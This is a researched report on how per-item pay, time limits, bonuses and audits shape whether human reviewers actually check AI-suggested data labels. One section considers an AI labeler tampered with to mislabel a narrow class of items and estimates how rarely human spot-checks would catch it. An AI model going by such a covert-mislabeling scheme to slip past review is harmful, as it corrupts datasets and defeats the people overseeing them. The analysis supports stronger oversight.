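# How pay, speed targets and quality scores affect whether data annotators check AI-suggested labels

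## What reviewers of AI-suggested labels do

Data annotators label material such as photographs, documents or chatbot answers so that developers can use it to train or test an AI system. Annotators used to make most labels from scratch. Now an AI often labels the item first and a person reviews its label, a practice known as pre-annotation. According to *DALL* (2026), a paper on labeling with language models, people increasingly validate or correct labels. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, describe pre-annotation as a particularly common form of AI-assisted work and note that the major labeling platforms support it.

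An AI suggests a label, and a person called the reviewer approves or corrects it. The reviewer usually works for a vendor, a company or platform that supplies labels to the AI developer, its client. A reviewer can approve a suggestion in about a second. Checking it takes longer, and the reviewer may gain or lose by doing so.

### One item, from suggestion to dataset

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers a task that is a good example of reviewing AI-suggested labels. Each worker saw a table of greenhouse gas emissions from a company report and a statement that, according to the AI, the company's 2020 "Scope 3" emissions (indirect ones, such as business travel) were 533. The worker then marked the statement "Correct" or "Incorrect". Half of the workers who chose "Incorrect" also had to type in the right value.

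To check the suggestion, a reviewer has to find the Scope 3 row and the 2020 column, read the number, and then go through the rules at the foot of the screen. The figure must cover the whole company. It must be an absolute amount in tonnes of CO2 or its equivalent, and it must fit the official definition of the scope. Participants spent 71 seconds on average on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each later one. Approving unread takes one click. (The researchers wrote the "AI" suggestions themselves, which let them control exactly which ones were wrong.)

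Commercial software works similarly. The help page *model assisted labeling* for Labelbox, a major platform, explains that a suggestion becomes a final label only after a person reviews and submits the item. HumanSignal's *Import pre-annotated data into Label Studio* describes the same steps for a rival tool. The software can record the submission, and Labelbox also logs the time spent, but neither record proves that anyone read the item.

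After an annotator submits a label, a second person may review it. Labelbox's *Workflows* describes a default sequence in which an item goes from labeling to review, then to rework if the reviewer rejects it, and otherwise to "done". A project manager can set the probability that an item is reviewed, for example to 40%. *Two-tier sampled review*, from Kognic, another annotation company, gives a default of 20%. Rejected items go back for correction until they pass. The items outside the sample wait while a manager decides, based on the sample's results, whether to have them reviewed too or send them on. Kognic uses two of these review phases in sequence. If each phase samples 20% of items independently and the manager releases the rest both times, 64% of items reach the client without a review.

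The label then enters a dataset. A wrong label in a training set trains a model to give the wrong answer, and a wrong label in a test set causes a model's correct answer to be marked as an error.

### Two kinds of mistake

A reviewer can go wrong by leaving a bad suggestion alone or by interfering with a good one. Beck and colleagues sort the possibilities into four cells:

| | Suggestion is right | Suggestion is wrong |
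|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer approves it** | Correct decision | Undercorrection |
| **Reviewer changes or rejects it** | Overcorrection | Correct decision (a catch) |

Each rate is calculated from a single column. The undercorrection rate is the number of wrong suggestions approved, divided by all wrong suggestions. The catch rate is the share of wrong suggestions not approved, so the two add up to 100%. The overcorrection rate is the number of right suggestions changed, divided by all right suggestions. The number of items in the right-hand column depends on the AI error rate, *p*, which is the share of suggestions that are wrong.

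Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 items and *p* is 5%, so 50 suggestions are wrong and 950 are right. The reviewer catches 30 of the wrong suggestions and needlessly changes 10 of the right ones. The catch rate is 60%, undercorrection is 40%, and overcorrection is about 1%. Yin and colleagues use a simpler model without overcorrection, in which the share of correct final labels is 1 − *p*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the catch rate. Their formula gives 98% here, and the 10 needless changes lower the share to 97%.

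Beck and colleagues count a wrong suggestion as handled correctly once the reviewer marks it incorrect, even if the reviewer then enters another wrong value and leaves an error in the dataset.

Filling in the table requires knowing the correct label for each item, which published accounts of review often don't include. *Affordance2Action* (2026), a robotics paper, reports that reviewers accepted 76.6% of one set of 500 AI-drawn image outlines, corrected 21.2% and rejected 2.2%, at 4.5 seconds each. These figures are row totals, so the accepted share combines good outlines with bad ones that the reviewers let through, in unknown proportions.

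An audit's pass rate has the same weakness, because a high rate may mean good labels or inattentive inspectors. For *RSReasoner* (2026), a project on geospatial images, people inspected a random sample of 6,523 AI-verified items and rejected 295, or 4.5%. The true error rate is 4.5% if the inspectors caught every error and rejected no correct items, but about 7.5% if they caught only 60% of errors.

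Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In the table it appears as undercorrection.

### Where people review AI labels now

Some of the largest labeling operations involve images. *SAM 3* (2025) describes how Meta built the training data for a model that finds and outlines every instance of a named thing in a picture. One AI proposed a phrase, another drew the outlines, and people accepted or rejected the outlines based on quality and relevance. People then checked whether the AI had missed any instances, and manually corrected the images that failed. The first phase of this work produced 4.3 million image-phrase pairs.

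In the next phase, Meta used those human verdicts to train AI verifiers, which took over much of the checking and roughly doubled the output. People still checked the hardest cases. An approval in the first phase therefore settled the decision on one image and also helped train the verifiers. Careless approvals would have made the verifiers lenient on a far larger scale, since the second phase added 122 million pairs.

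Annotation projects now commonly send people the hard cases. For *HiFi-UMI* (2026), a robotics dataset, annotators concentrate on low-confidence AI labels and on samples that automatic checks flagged. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) says the dominant way to combine people and language models in text labeling is to choose which cases go to people based on confidence.

For *iWorld-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that simulate environments, OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled 330,000 video clips, and three models from other companies judged each label. People reviewed the 61,380 clips on which the models disagreed, and they could see the original label and the models' verdicts. They also spot-checked 10,000 (under 4%) of the clips on which all the models agreed.

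Routing changes a reviewer's job because it changes how often the suggestions they see are wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI and human raters fact-check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while a majority vote of the human raters reached 71.3%. A reviewer who gets only those sentences would see a wrong suggestion about two times in five. On the remaining sentences, the AI erred about 8% of the time, calculated from the same figures. A reviewer spot-checking those would see about twelve good suggestions for every bad one, and could reasonably start to expect the next to be good.

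Jain and colleagues also found that showing raters the AI's label, explanation and confidence together led to over-reliance, while showing only search results and evidence encouraged better-calibrated trust. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of subjective text labeling, crowdworkers were also biased toward the suggested labels.

Rating chatbot answers is mostly a different task from reviewing suggested labels, since the rater often starts without a suggested verdict. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes OpenAI contractors who read a real user's prompt, summarize the request, and then rate and critique several ChatGPT answers. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that some contractors check the work of others, on projects that can include more than ten thousand people. Vendors have dismissed contractors for secretly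 using AI to do the rating. Contractors who check ratings may therefore be reviewing an AI's judgment without knowing it.

The last use is the human spot-check of an AI that grades or labels data in bulk. Language models now rate search results at Google. *AIRS* (Yang, Do and colleagues, 2026) reports that this work was expensive and took human experts several days. Researchers also have models label their research data. For *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark on public comments about proposed US regulations, a model produced every label, and one of the researchers checked a sample with the model's label in view. The researcher agreed with the model on 97 of the 102 items they could decide. The paper rightly calls this a verification check and not a blind re-annotation, because someone labeling the same items without seeing the model's answer might have disagreed more often.

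### Why a spot-check on an AI labeler matters

Labeling errors matter more when the labels are used to train another AI. In Constitutional AI, a model replaced the people who judged which of two answers was less harmful, according to *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026). The model compares the answers using a written list of principles. Its preferences train a reward model, which scores answers, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, finds that such AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks like summarization and dialogue, at much lower cost.

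Humans and AI make different kinds of labeling errors, however. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as "low-noise, high-bias". Tired or confused people tend to err in different directions, so some of their errors cancel out over many labels. An AI judge that favors longer answers, a known fault, favors them every time. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models supervised by an AI judge may inherit and amplify its flaws. The contrast is slightly oversimplified, since groups of people share biases too, but it explains why collecting more labels from an AI doesn't correct its bias.

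Other automatic checks may also miss the fault. The three verifying models in *iWorld-Bench* come from different families, which helps catch errors peculiar to GPT-4o but not errors that all four models share. If the labeler is faulty or someone has tampered with it, the person doing the spot-check may be the only one in a position to notice.

That protection can be weak when errors are rare. If someone altered an AI labeler to mislabel one narrow kind of item, affecting 50 labels out of 100,000, overall accuracy would hardly change. A reviewer who spot-checks 1,000 labels at random has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the 50. The chance of both seeing and catching one is about 26% if the reviewer catches 60% of the errors they see, and about 10% if they catch 20%. A larger sample would help only to the extent that the reviewer examines the labels in it.

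### Skill, attention and reward

Reviewers miss wrong suggestions for several reasons, which call for different remedies. One reason is lack of skill. In the emissions experiment, participants caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of the values taken from the wrong cell of the table. When spotting the error required understanding the annotation rules, they caught 31%. On one table the suggestion was technically right, but recognizing this took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants handled it correctly. Haste doesn't seem to explain these results, since Beck and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 55 seconds both on the items they got right and on those they got wrong. Clearer rules or better training might help such reviewers, but paying them more won't by itself improve their understanding of the rules.

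A reviewer who knows the rules and intends to apply them may still stop paying attention after a long run of good suggestions. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns project leaders that reviewing can be almost as tedious as annotating, and that people avoid the effort when they can. Changes to the reviewing screen can help. Jain and colleagues cite evidence that people rely less on an AI if they must commit to their own answer before seeing its advice.

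Reviewers may also skip checking because it earns them nothing extra. Yin and colleagues model a reviewer who chooses how much effort to spend, prefers to spend less, and knows that the client typically can't observe it. If the expected payment is the same either way, the reviewer's best strategy is to submit the AI's output unchanged, however skilled or alert they are. Jain and colleagues make a similar point from the psychological literature, where people often over-rely on AI after rationally weighing the effort of checking against its benefits. "Automation bias" is then a slightly misleading name for this over-reliance, because the reviewer may have judged the situation accurately.

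These causes overlap. Reviewers can resist boredom more easily when they have something to gain or lose by it, and they never get better at checks they aren't paid to do. One contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox about giving the work "zero attention" and choosing answers at random, which could be a matter of attention or of reward. But the contractor also described deliberately picking the worst answer, which is sabotage and isn't covered by these causes.

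This report focuses on lack of reward, the cause of poor checking that clients and vendors control most directly, through what they pay for, how fast they expect the work and how they score it. Lack of reward can also make remedies for the other causes fail, since even a well-trained, alert reviewer who loses money on every careful check has a good reason to stop checking.

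## How annotation vendors pay reviewers

Vendors pay by the item, by the hour, or by the hour up to a limit on each item. Few sources report pay for reviewing suggested labels separately from pay for labeling from scratch or rating chatbot answers, so most known rates are for data workers in general.

### From the client's price to the worker's pay

A reviewer's pay depends first on the deal between the client and the vendor. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva counts at least 30 companies that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some, such as Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama, are outsourcing firms that typically employ or contract workers to serve a client. Others, such as Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI, are online platforms where large pools of people work by the task or project.

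If the client buys labels, the vendor quotes a price per label. Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data, says the vendor has to estimate how long a task will take, how many people will work on or review it, and what margin that leaves. The vendor keeps whatever it doesn't spend, so it gains when people work faster or for less pay. Crowdwork platforms instead pay the worker the client's price minus a fee, according to ICCR, an investor coalition.

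Suppose a client pays 30 cents per label and the vendor wants to keep 10 cents. If one label in five gets a second check at the same rate, the vendor can pay about 17 cents per item. To earn $15 an hour at that rate, reviewers have to finish an item every 40 seconds. The client's price and the vendor's margin therefore largely determine how much checking a reviewer has time to do, even though the client never specified a time per item.

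A vendor that sells hours can use a "cost-plus" contract, as Mercor does. The client and vendor agree on the worker's hourly pay, and the vendor adds a fixed percentage. The vendor then loses nothing when a reviewer slows down to check, though the client pays more per label. Mercor says the client and vendor can also agree on what share of the work gets a second review. That agreement doesn't specify how many errors may remain.

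Some vendors hire reviewers through subcontractors. GlobalLogic, which supplies raters for Google's AI products, hires some of them directly and others through at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. One worker alleged that GlobalLogic's direct hires with specialist backgrounds, known as "super raters", earned $28 to $32 an hour, while subcontracted workers earned $18 to $22 for the same work, Business Standard reported.

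Vendors may have little room to raise these rates on their own. Silva reports that one client can account for 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue. US raters who worked for Appen on a Google project won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. About a year later, in 2024, Google ended the contract, which had brought in roughly 30% of Appen's revenue. Google said it wanted to improve efficiency and would move the work to new suppliers. The timing doesn't prove that Google ended the contract because of the raise, but other vendors could easily conclude that it did.

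### Per-item pay

A per-item rate is usually an hourly wage divided by an estimate of how many items an annotator can finish in an hour. For *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025), a paper on memory for language models, researchers paid annotators $5 for 40 samples. They estimated that this would take at most 30 minutes, or 45 seconds per sample, which works out to at least $10 an hour. An annotator who took 90 seconds per sample would have earned $5 an hour, and one who took 15 seconds would have earned $30.

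Scale AI told Silva that contributors to its Remotasks platform are independent contractors who earn a fee per task, and that it has safeguards to keep their earnings at or above the local minimum wage. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* reports that former Scale AI employees described a mechanism, similar to Uber's surge pricing, that adjusts pay according to how many annotators are available and how urgent the job is. That account draws on reporting from 2023, and Scale AI may have changed its method since.

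Clients on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Toloka propose a fixed sum for each unit of work, according to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a study of crowdsourced fact-checking. On Prolific, a platform popular with researchers, clients have to estimate the completion time and offer a minimum payment based on an hourly rate. This makes the assumed speed explicit, but a worker who takes longer than the estimate still earns less per hour.

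Per-item work pays worst outside rich countries. For *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who use microtask platforms, most often Microsoft's UHRS, which they reach through vendors such as Clickworker and Appen. Respondents earned $1.22 an hour on average, and one reported waiting 39 days for Clickworker to release a payment. For *An AI job boom?*, Yang (2026) interviewed ten data workers in China and Australia. Those doing general tasks, such as drawing boxes on images, normally received A$6 a day or less.

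Yang also found that US platforms generally pay on submission, while Chinese ones often pay only after the work passes an assessment. Payment after assessment could give reviewers a reason to check AI-suggested labels, but that depends on whether the assessor would notice an error the reviewer had approved. Yang's interviewees didn't know whether a person or an AI assessed their work.

### Do rates fall when the AI goes first?

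No public record seems to compare a vendor's pay rate for pre-annotated items with its rate for labeling the same items from scratch. Nondisclosure agreements are common in this work, which would make such a comparison hard to publish.

One might expect lower rates, though, because vendors base per-item prices on expected time and suggestions are supposed to save time. *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for searching text and images, illustrates the possible gap. Its annotators took an average of 10 minutes per question, and the people who then validated their labels took 4 minutes. At the project's base rate of $7 an hour, that is $1.17 of labor to annotate a question and 47 cents to validate one.

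Sacra's *Per-Unit Pricing Fuels Scale Growth*, an analysis for investors, argues that Scale AI profits from better pre-labeling because contractors finish more items per hour while clients still pay per item. Scale AI's margin grows only if its labor cost per item falls, so the analysis implies that workers receive less for each pre-annotated item. However, it gives no rates, and Scale AI might share some of the savings with them.

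A lower rate isn't unfair in itself if reviewing really is faster. But it could discourage checking if the vendor bases it on reviewers' average time. That average would include people who approve suggestions without reading them, and their speed would lower the rate for careful reviewers too.

### Hourly pay and tracked time

Vendors that pay by the hour often monitor the worker's computer to verify the hours. Mercor says Hubstaff, a time-tracking program, is a common choice. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature, describes how a writer called Katya had to install monitoring software before starting a Mercor project. She had first come to the company through a recruitment ad offering $45 an hour and up.

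Advertised rates vary widely. The job board AITraining.jobs listed a median of $50 an hour across 49 platforms on December 5, 2026 (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026). For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, the site's *The AI Training Rate Card* gives a median of $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. The newsletter Breaking Even This Week puts general work at DataAnnotation, a platform widely linked to Surge AI, at $20 to $50.

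Workers report earning much less. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and found median pay of $15 an hour. Part-time employees, the largest group, had a median of $14.60, against $21 for full-time employees and $20.50 for independent contractors. The survey went out through social media and worker networks, so it may have attracted people with grievances. The job board's figure isn't representative either, because it counts openings, not the hours of work each one provides. Pay for general reviewing is probably closer to the survey's figure, because many of the high advertised rates are for specialists.

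According to Tech Policy Press, Sama employs its workers rather than using the per-task contracts common on platforms. Just Tech nevertheless lists Sama among companies whose workers earn less than $2 an hour.

### Hourly pay with a limit on each item

Some hourly jobs pay for only a set number of minutes per item. A worker at Telus, which supplies search and content raters to Google, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about having five paid minutes to decide whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video ran for three hours. Someone who spent ten minutes checking would still be paid for five. At $14 an hour, a rate that Telus workers reported, that person would earn $1.17 for the item, or about $7 an hour.

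This arrangement works like hourly pay up to the time limit, provided the vendor pays for the time the reviewer actually uses. Past the limit, it works like per-item pay, because the reviewer earns nothing for extra time. The limit therefore matters most on hard items, where a reviewer would need longer to find out whether the suggested label is wrong.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes hourly pay on Scale AI's Outlier platform that drops when the time allotted for a task runs out. One worker in the UK started at $15 an hour. On some projects, a worker who also exceeds the overtime allowance gets nothing for the task, not even for the time within the original limit. Near that deadline, a worker earns more by submitting hasty work on time than by submitting correct work late.

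These practices have led to lawsuits. Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, alleges that Scale AI recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, then cut or denied pay when they exceeded time limits, according to New England Biz Law Update (2025). Clarkson Law Firm has filed class actions for workers against Scale AI and Surge AI over minimum wages, overtime and unpaid training. Scale AI has paid $12.5 million to settle claims that it misclassified workers as contractors, according to the law firm King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*.

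### Bonuses and pay grades

Mercor describes several additions to base pay, including a bonus per completed task, a per-task rate that varies with quality, and a bonus for working a target number of hours. Only the quality adjustment gives reviewers a reason to check the AI's labels, and Mercor warns that it requires an objective measure of quality and tends to cause disputes. *MRMR* adjusted its $7 hourly base rate by about 10% for quality. That changes pay by at most about 70 cents an hour, much less than a reviewer on per-item pay could gain by working twice as fast.

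Pay grades mostly reflect qualifications. At GlobalLogic, generalist raters without promotions earn $16 to $19.57 an hour and super raters $20 to $30, according to a staff survey published by the Alphabet Workers Union. The union says raises after a promotion are small, late or nonexistent. The higher pay may attract people who are better at spotting errors, but it doesn't give them a reason to look for errors once hired unless careful work leads to a higher grade.

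### Unpaid time

Headline pay rates leave out a lot of unpaid working time. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Training was unpaid for 56% of independent contractors and 10% of full-time employees. More than half of all respondents weren't paid for the tests that qualify people for projects.

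The UK worker in AlgorithmWatch's account spent 36 hours on paid tasks and 12 on unpaid training over three months. If every paid hour earned the starting rate of $15, the worker averaged $11.25 an hour across all 48 hours. According to TIME, an earlier study by Fairwork, a research project that rates platforms, found that 250 workers spent 26.8% of their time on unpaid activities and earned $2.15 an hour once that time was counted.

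When training is unpaid, reviewers who study the guidelines bear part of the cost of accurate labels, while the client gets most of the benefit. Yet this study may be what reviewers most need to check labels well, since participants in the emissions experiment missed most of the errors that required an understanding of the rules.

When work is scarce, whether careful checking lowers per-item earnings can depend on how the platform hands out items. If a reviewer has only 50 items available that day, checking them carefully takes up free time but doesn't reduce pay. If thousands of workers share one queue, however, the fastest get the most items, so careful checking can reduce a reviewer's pay. Outlier workers described this kind of race to AlgorithmWatch, with some people staying up all night to catch new tasks.

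### The threat of removal

A vendor can also stop giving a reviewer work. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension. One former Outlier worker lost access for three months and got it back only because a manager intervened. An Outlier worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that a suspension also wiped out $20 to $30 in earnings.

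A reviewer who is suspended or removed loses far more money than is at stake on any single item. The median respondent worked 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour, so a three-month suspension would cost such a worker about $5,700. Even a small change in the risk of removal can therefore outweigh what a reviewer would gain or lose by checking one label. Whether that risk encourages checking depends on which behavior the vendor punishes. A worker at a GlobalLogic subcontractor recalled a manager warning raters that they would lose their jobs unless they worked faster, which is a reason to check less. A vendor that removed people for approving wrong suggestions would give them a strong reason to check more, if it could detect those approvals.

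In the same survey, only 14% of workers said their employer had made the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear. Workers who are unsure what would get them removed may focus on speed, which they can see on a timer, because they can't see how many errors they have missed.

The threat is also less effective when careful workers expect to lose the job anyway. Katya's project paused two days after she began, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. Mercor ended a larger project for Meta, called Musen, which had employed about 5,000 people at its peak and paid $21 an hour. It then invited workers to join a very similar project at $16 an hour, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*. In the offer email, Mercor cited steadier work and higher caps on weekly hours. One contractor who switched said the tasks were nearly identical, while Mercor's head of communications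 called the workers' claims inaccurate, according to VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. A reviewer who has been through this has less reason to give up earnings today to protect a reputation with the vendor.

Higher pay doesn't necessarily bring job security. In *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling*, Bitter (2026) reports that contractors who train Google's AI through Uber said they earned more per hour than in similar jobs but also described opaque dismissals.

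### What vendors say about the choice

Mercor recommends hourly pay, at least at the start of a project. It argues that people on per-task pay rush, take shortcuts, do as little as they can without getting into trouble, and skip the harder tasks. It adds that instructions change constantly, and that each change means renegotiating the price per task. Mercor admits that hourly pay gives people no reason to be efficient, and suggests hiring good people, monitoring their time and perhaps capping the paid time per task. Mercor has a commercial interest in this advice because its fee is a percentage of workers' pay.

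In *Should You Pay Per Task or By Hour?*, Pareto, another vendor, argues instead for payment per task. It says hourly pay encourages people to work slowly on purpose and underpays experts who are fast and accurate. It acknowledges that published research suggests labelers in general prefer hourly pay, but reports that the experts it surveyed strongly preferred payment per task. It doesn't say how many experts it surveyed. Pareto also accepts that hourly pay suits complex or changing work.

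Neither Mercor nor Pareto gives error rates under hourly or per-item pay. Mercor's worry about shortcuts seems the more serious one for the review of suggested labels. Someone answering from scratch has to write something, even if it is bad, but a reviewer can approve a suggestion without reading it and submit a label that looks exactly like careful work. The fast experts Pareto describes do exist, but per-item pay rewards them in the same way as reviewers who never look. Hourly pay removes the direct reward for rushing but doesn't add one for catching errors.

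### An experiment with clearer instructions and a bonus

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested whether better conditions lead to better labels. They recruited 307 people on Prolific to mark each of 100 photographs of building entrances, without AI suggestions, as barrier-free or not for a wheelchair user. Half of the entrances were barrier-free.

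The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three sets of instructions. The "standards" group was told only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. The "rules" group got specific criteria, for example that a doorstep could be at most 2 cm high and that a ramp must have a handrail. A third group got an incomplete version of the rules. Within each group, some people received only a base payment of £4.50, and others could earn a £3 bonus on top of it. The researchers picked 10 of each eligible person's 100 answers at random and paid the bonus if at least 8 were correct.

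| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standards | 74.9% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
| Rules | 85.6% |
| No bonus (all instructions) | 78.2% |
| Bonus (all instructions) | 80.1% |
| Rules and bonus | 86.7% |

Clear rules raised accuracy by almost 11 percentage points, and the bonus raised it by about 2. The effect of the bonus was statistically significant only among people with the full rules, which suggests that motivation helps little when people don't know what to look for. People who could earn the bonus spent longer on each image (3.14 seconds against 2.47), which may mean they tried harder. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the rules, because the researchers used those same rules to decide which answers were correct.

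The paper's subtitle credits "higher pay", and the researchers' later commentary, *Better pay, clearer guidance* (2025), also discusses the results as an effect of increased pay. But the extra £3 depended on accuracy, and nobody in the experiment received a higher flat rate, so the study can't show whether raising a flat rate alone would improve labels. The incentive was also weaker than £3 suggests. Someone with 75% accuracy would pass the 8-in-10 test about 53% of the time, and someone with 85% accuracy about 82% of the time. The more accurate person's 10 extra correct answers would therefore earn about 88 pence more on average.

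The same bonus would give reviewers even less reason to check suggested labels. If the AI were right 95% of the time, a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would earn the £3 about 99 times out of 100.

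## What a reviewer earns by checking and by approving unread

Unlike the £3 bonus, ordinary per-item pay doesn't depend on accuracy, so a reviewer who approves every suggestion unread can earn several times as much as one who checks. The example below uses invented numbers to show how big that gap can be and how large a penalty would be needed to close it.

### A worked example

A vendor pays 3 cents per item. Approving a suggestion unread takes 10 seconds, including the wait for the next item to load. Checking a suggestion takes 40 seconds, and correcting a wrong one takes another 60. The AI is wrong on 5% of items, and a reviewer who checks every suggestion finds 90% of the errors.

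An approve-all reviewer, who accepts every suggestion without reading it, finishes 360 items an hour and earns $10.80. A careful reviewer spends 40 seconds on every item and corrects 4.5% of them (90% of the 5% that are wrong), which adds an average of 2.7 seconds per item. At 42.7 seconds each, the careful reviewer finishes about 84 items an hour and earns $2.53.

| | Approve-all reviewer | Careful reviewer |
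|---|---|---|
| Time per item | 10 seconds | 42.7 seconds |
| Items per hour | 360 | 84 |
| Earnings per hour | $10.80 | $2.53 |
| Correct final labels | 95% | 99.5% |

The client pays the same for both sets of labels. It gets nothing for its money from the reviewer who approves everything, because the AI's labels are still 95% correct, as they were before the review.

Approving items unread pays 4.27 times as much per hour as checking them, and raising the rate per item wouldn't change that ratio. For the careful reviewer to earn $10.80 an hour, the vendor would have to pay about 12.8 cents per item, and the approve-all reviewer would then earn about $46 an hour.

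### The penalty that would make checking pay

Suppose the client audits a random 5% of items, the auditor recognizes every wrong label, and the vendor deducts a penalty from the reviewer's pay for each error found. The reviewer then earns more by checking if the expected penalty avoided is larger than the earnings lost to the extra time.

Checking takes 32.7 seconds longer per item. A reviewer who approves everything earns 0.3 cents a second, so they could earn 9.8 cents in that time, over three times the pay for the item. Checking saves the reviewer a penalty only if the suggestion is wrong (5%), the check finds the error (90%) and the auditor would have looked at that item (5%). All three happen on about one item in 444. For checking to pay as well as approving unread, the penalty therefore has to be at least 444 times 9.8 cents, or about $44.

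In general, checking pays when

*F* > *vT* / (*apq*)

where *F* is the penalty per discovered error, *v* is what a second of the reviewer's time is worth, *T* is the extra seconds per item, *a* is the share of items audited, *p* is the AI error rate and *q* is the catch rate.

If the AI improves until only 1% of its suggestions are wrong, the required penalty rises to about $204. The reviewer still has to check every item to find the errors, so the extra time per item hardly changes (30.5 seconds instead of 32.7). At a 5% error rate, a careful reviewer catches one error in every 22 items, which takes about 12 extra minutes, or $2.18 in lost earnings. At 1%, catching one error takes 111 items and 57 extra minutes, or $10.18. The penalty has to be 20 times those amounts because the audit covers only one item in 20. Yin and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind for pay based on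 accuracy.

Both thresholds are based on a value of $10.80 an hour for the reviewer's time, which is right if the reviewer could spend it on similar work that nobody audits. If all the available work carries the same penalty, unread approval earns less, so the reviewer gives up less by checking. Checking then pays better once the penalty exceeds about $9.40, or about $46 if the AI error rate is 1%. But a $9.40 penalty works mainly by lowering the pay for unread approval to that of checking, about $2.33 an hour, and many reviewers would probably quit.

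### Hourly pay without a quota

If the vendor instead pays $15 an hour and sets no quota, the approve-all reviewer and the careful reviewer earn the same. Checking no longer reduces the reviewer's pay, but it raises the vendor's labor cost per label from about 4 cents to 18.

Nothing rewards checking, and a reviewer who approves an item unread every 43 seconds will have the same time log as a careful one. The only remaining reason not to check is the effort, which may be small. If a reviewer would want 1 cent per item to make up for that effort, a penalty of about $4.40 would be enough to make checking worthwhile when the error rate is 5% and 5% of items are audited, a tenth of the $44 needed under per-item pay.

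Higher hourly pay may also improve the work without any penalty. *The Multi-Dimensional Effects of Reciprocity on Worker Effort* (2012) reports a data-entry experiment for a charity in which workers on a higher fixed wage made fewer errors than those on a lower one, but entered about the same number of surveys.

### One measured task and one unmeasured task

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard theory of jobs in which the employer can measure only part of what it wants. In the simplest version, a worker divides attention between an unmeasured task, *t*₁, and a measured one, *t*₂. How burdensome the work is for the worker depends only on the total, *t*₁ + *t*₂. Pay is a fixed sum plus *α* for each unit of measured output.

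If the piece rate *α* is even slightly above zero, moving a minute of attention from the unmeasured task to the measured one raises the worker's pay without adding to their total effort. The worker therefore gives all their attention to the measured task. If *α* is zero, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide the time as the employer asks. The worker will still put in some effort, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people don't mind working up to a certain point.

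They then consider a job that is worthless to the employer unless the worker gives some attention to the unmeasured task. They prove that the best contract of this form is a fixed wage with no piece rate. Their example is a home remodeler, whose care is harder to measure than speed.

The theory fits review unusually well, because completing items is measured, looking for errors is not, and a review in which nobody looks for errors adds no value. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people when possible. A client can't easily do that with review, because an approval is only useful if the person who gives it has looked for errors.

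The theory shows only that hourly pay doesn't draw attention away from checking, not that it produces good reviewing. Without a reward, how much attention reviewers give depends on how much work they are willing to do anyway. The result also assumes that quality isn't measured at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers who use piece rates often monitor quality closely as well.

### Piece rates in work without AI

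The closest test in annotation is in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013). The researchers asked 356 Mechanical Turk workers to search graphs of stars' brightness for the small dips that a passing planet causes. The researchers had added artificial dips to some graphs, so they knew the right answers. They randomly assigned workers to different kinds of pay, none of which depended on accuracy.

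| | Paid per graph ($0.0331) | Paid per minute ($0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per graph | 21 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Share of dips found | 45.4% | 49.7% |
| Share of marks that were correct | 66.0% | 71.3% |
| Average hourly earnings | $5.58 | $4.80 |

Workers paid by the minute took over 60% longer and did somewhat better work. A third group, paid 2 cents for each dip they marked, marked about 40% more dips per graph than the others, and a larger share of their marks were wrong. On the hardest graphs, workers paid per graph found the smallest share of dips by far. This matters for review because the errors that are hardest to see are the most likely to need a slow check. Raising the piece rate may not help, since Mao and colleagues cite earlier crowdwork experiments in which higher pay per task led people to do more tasks but not to do them better.

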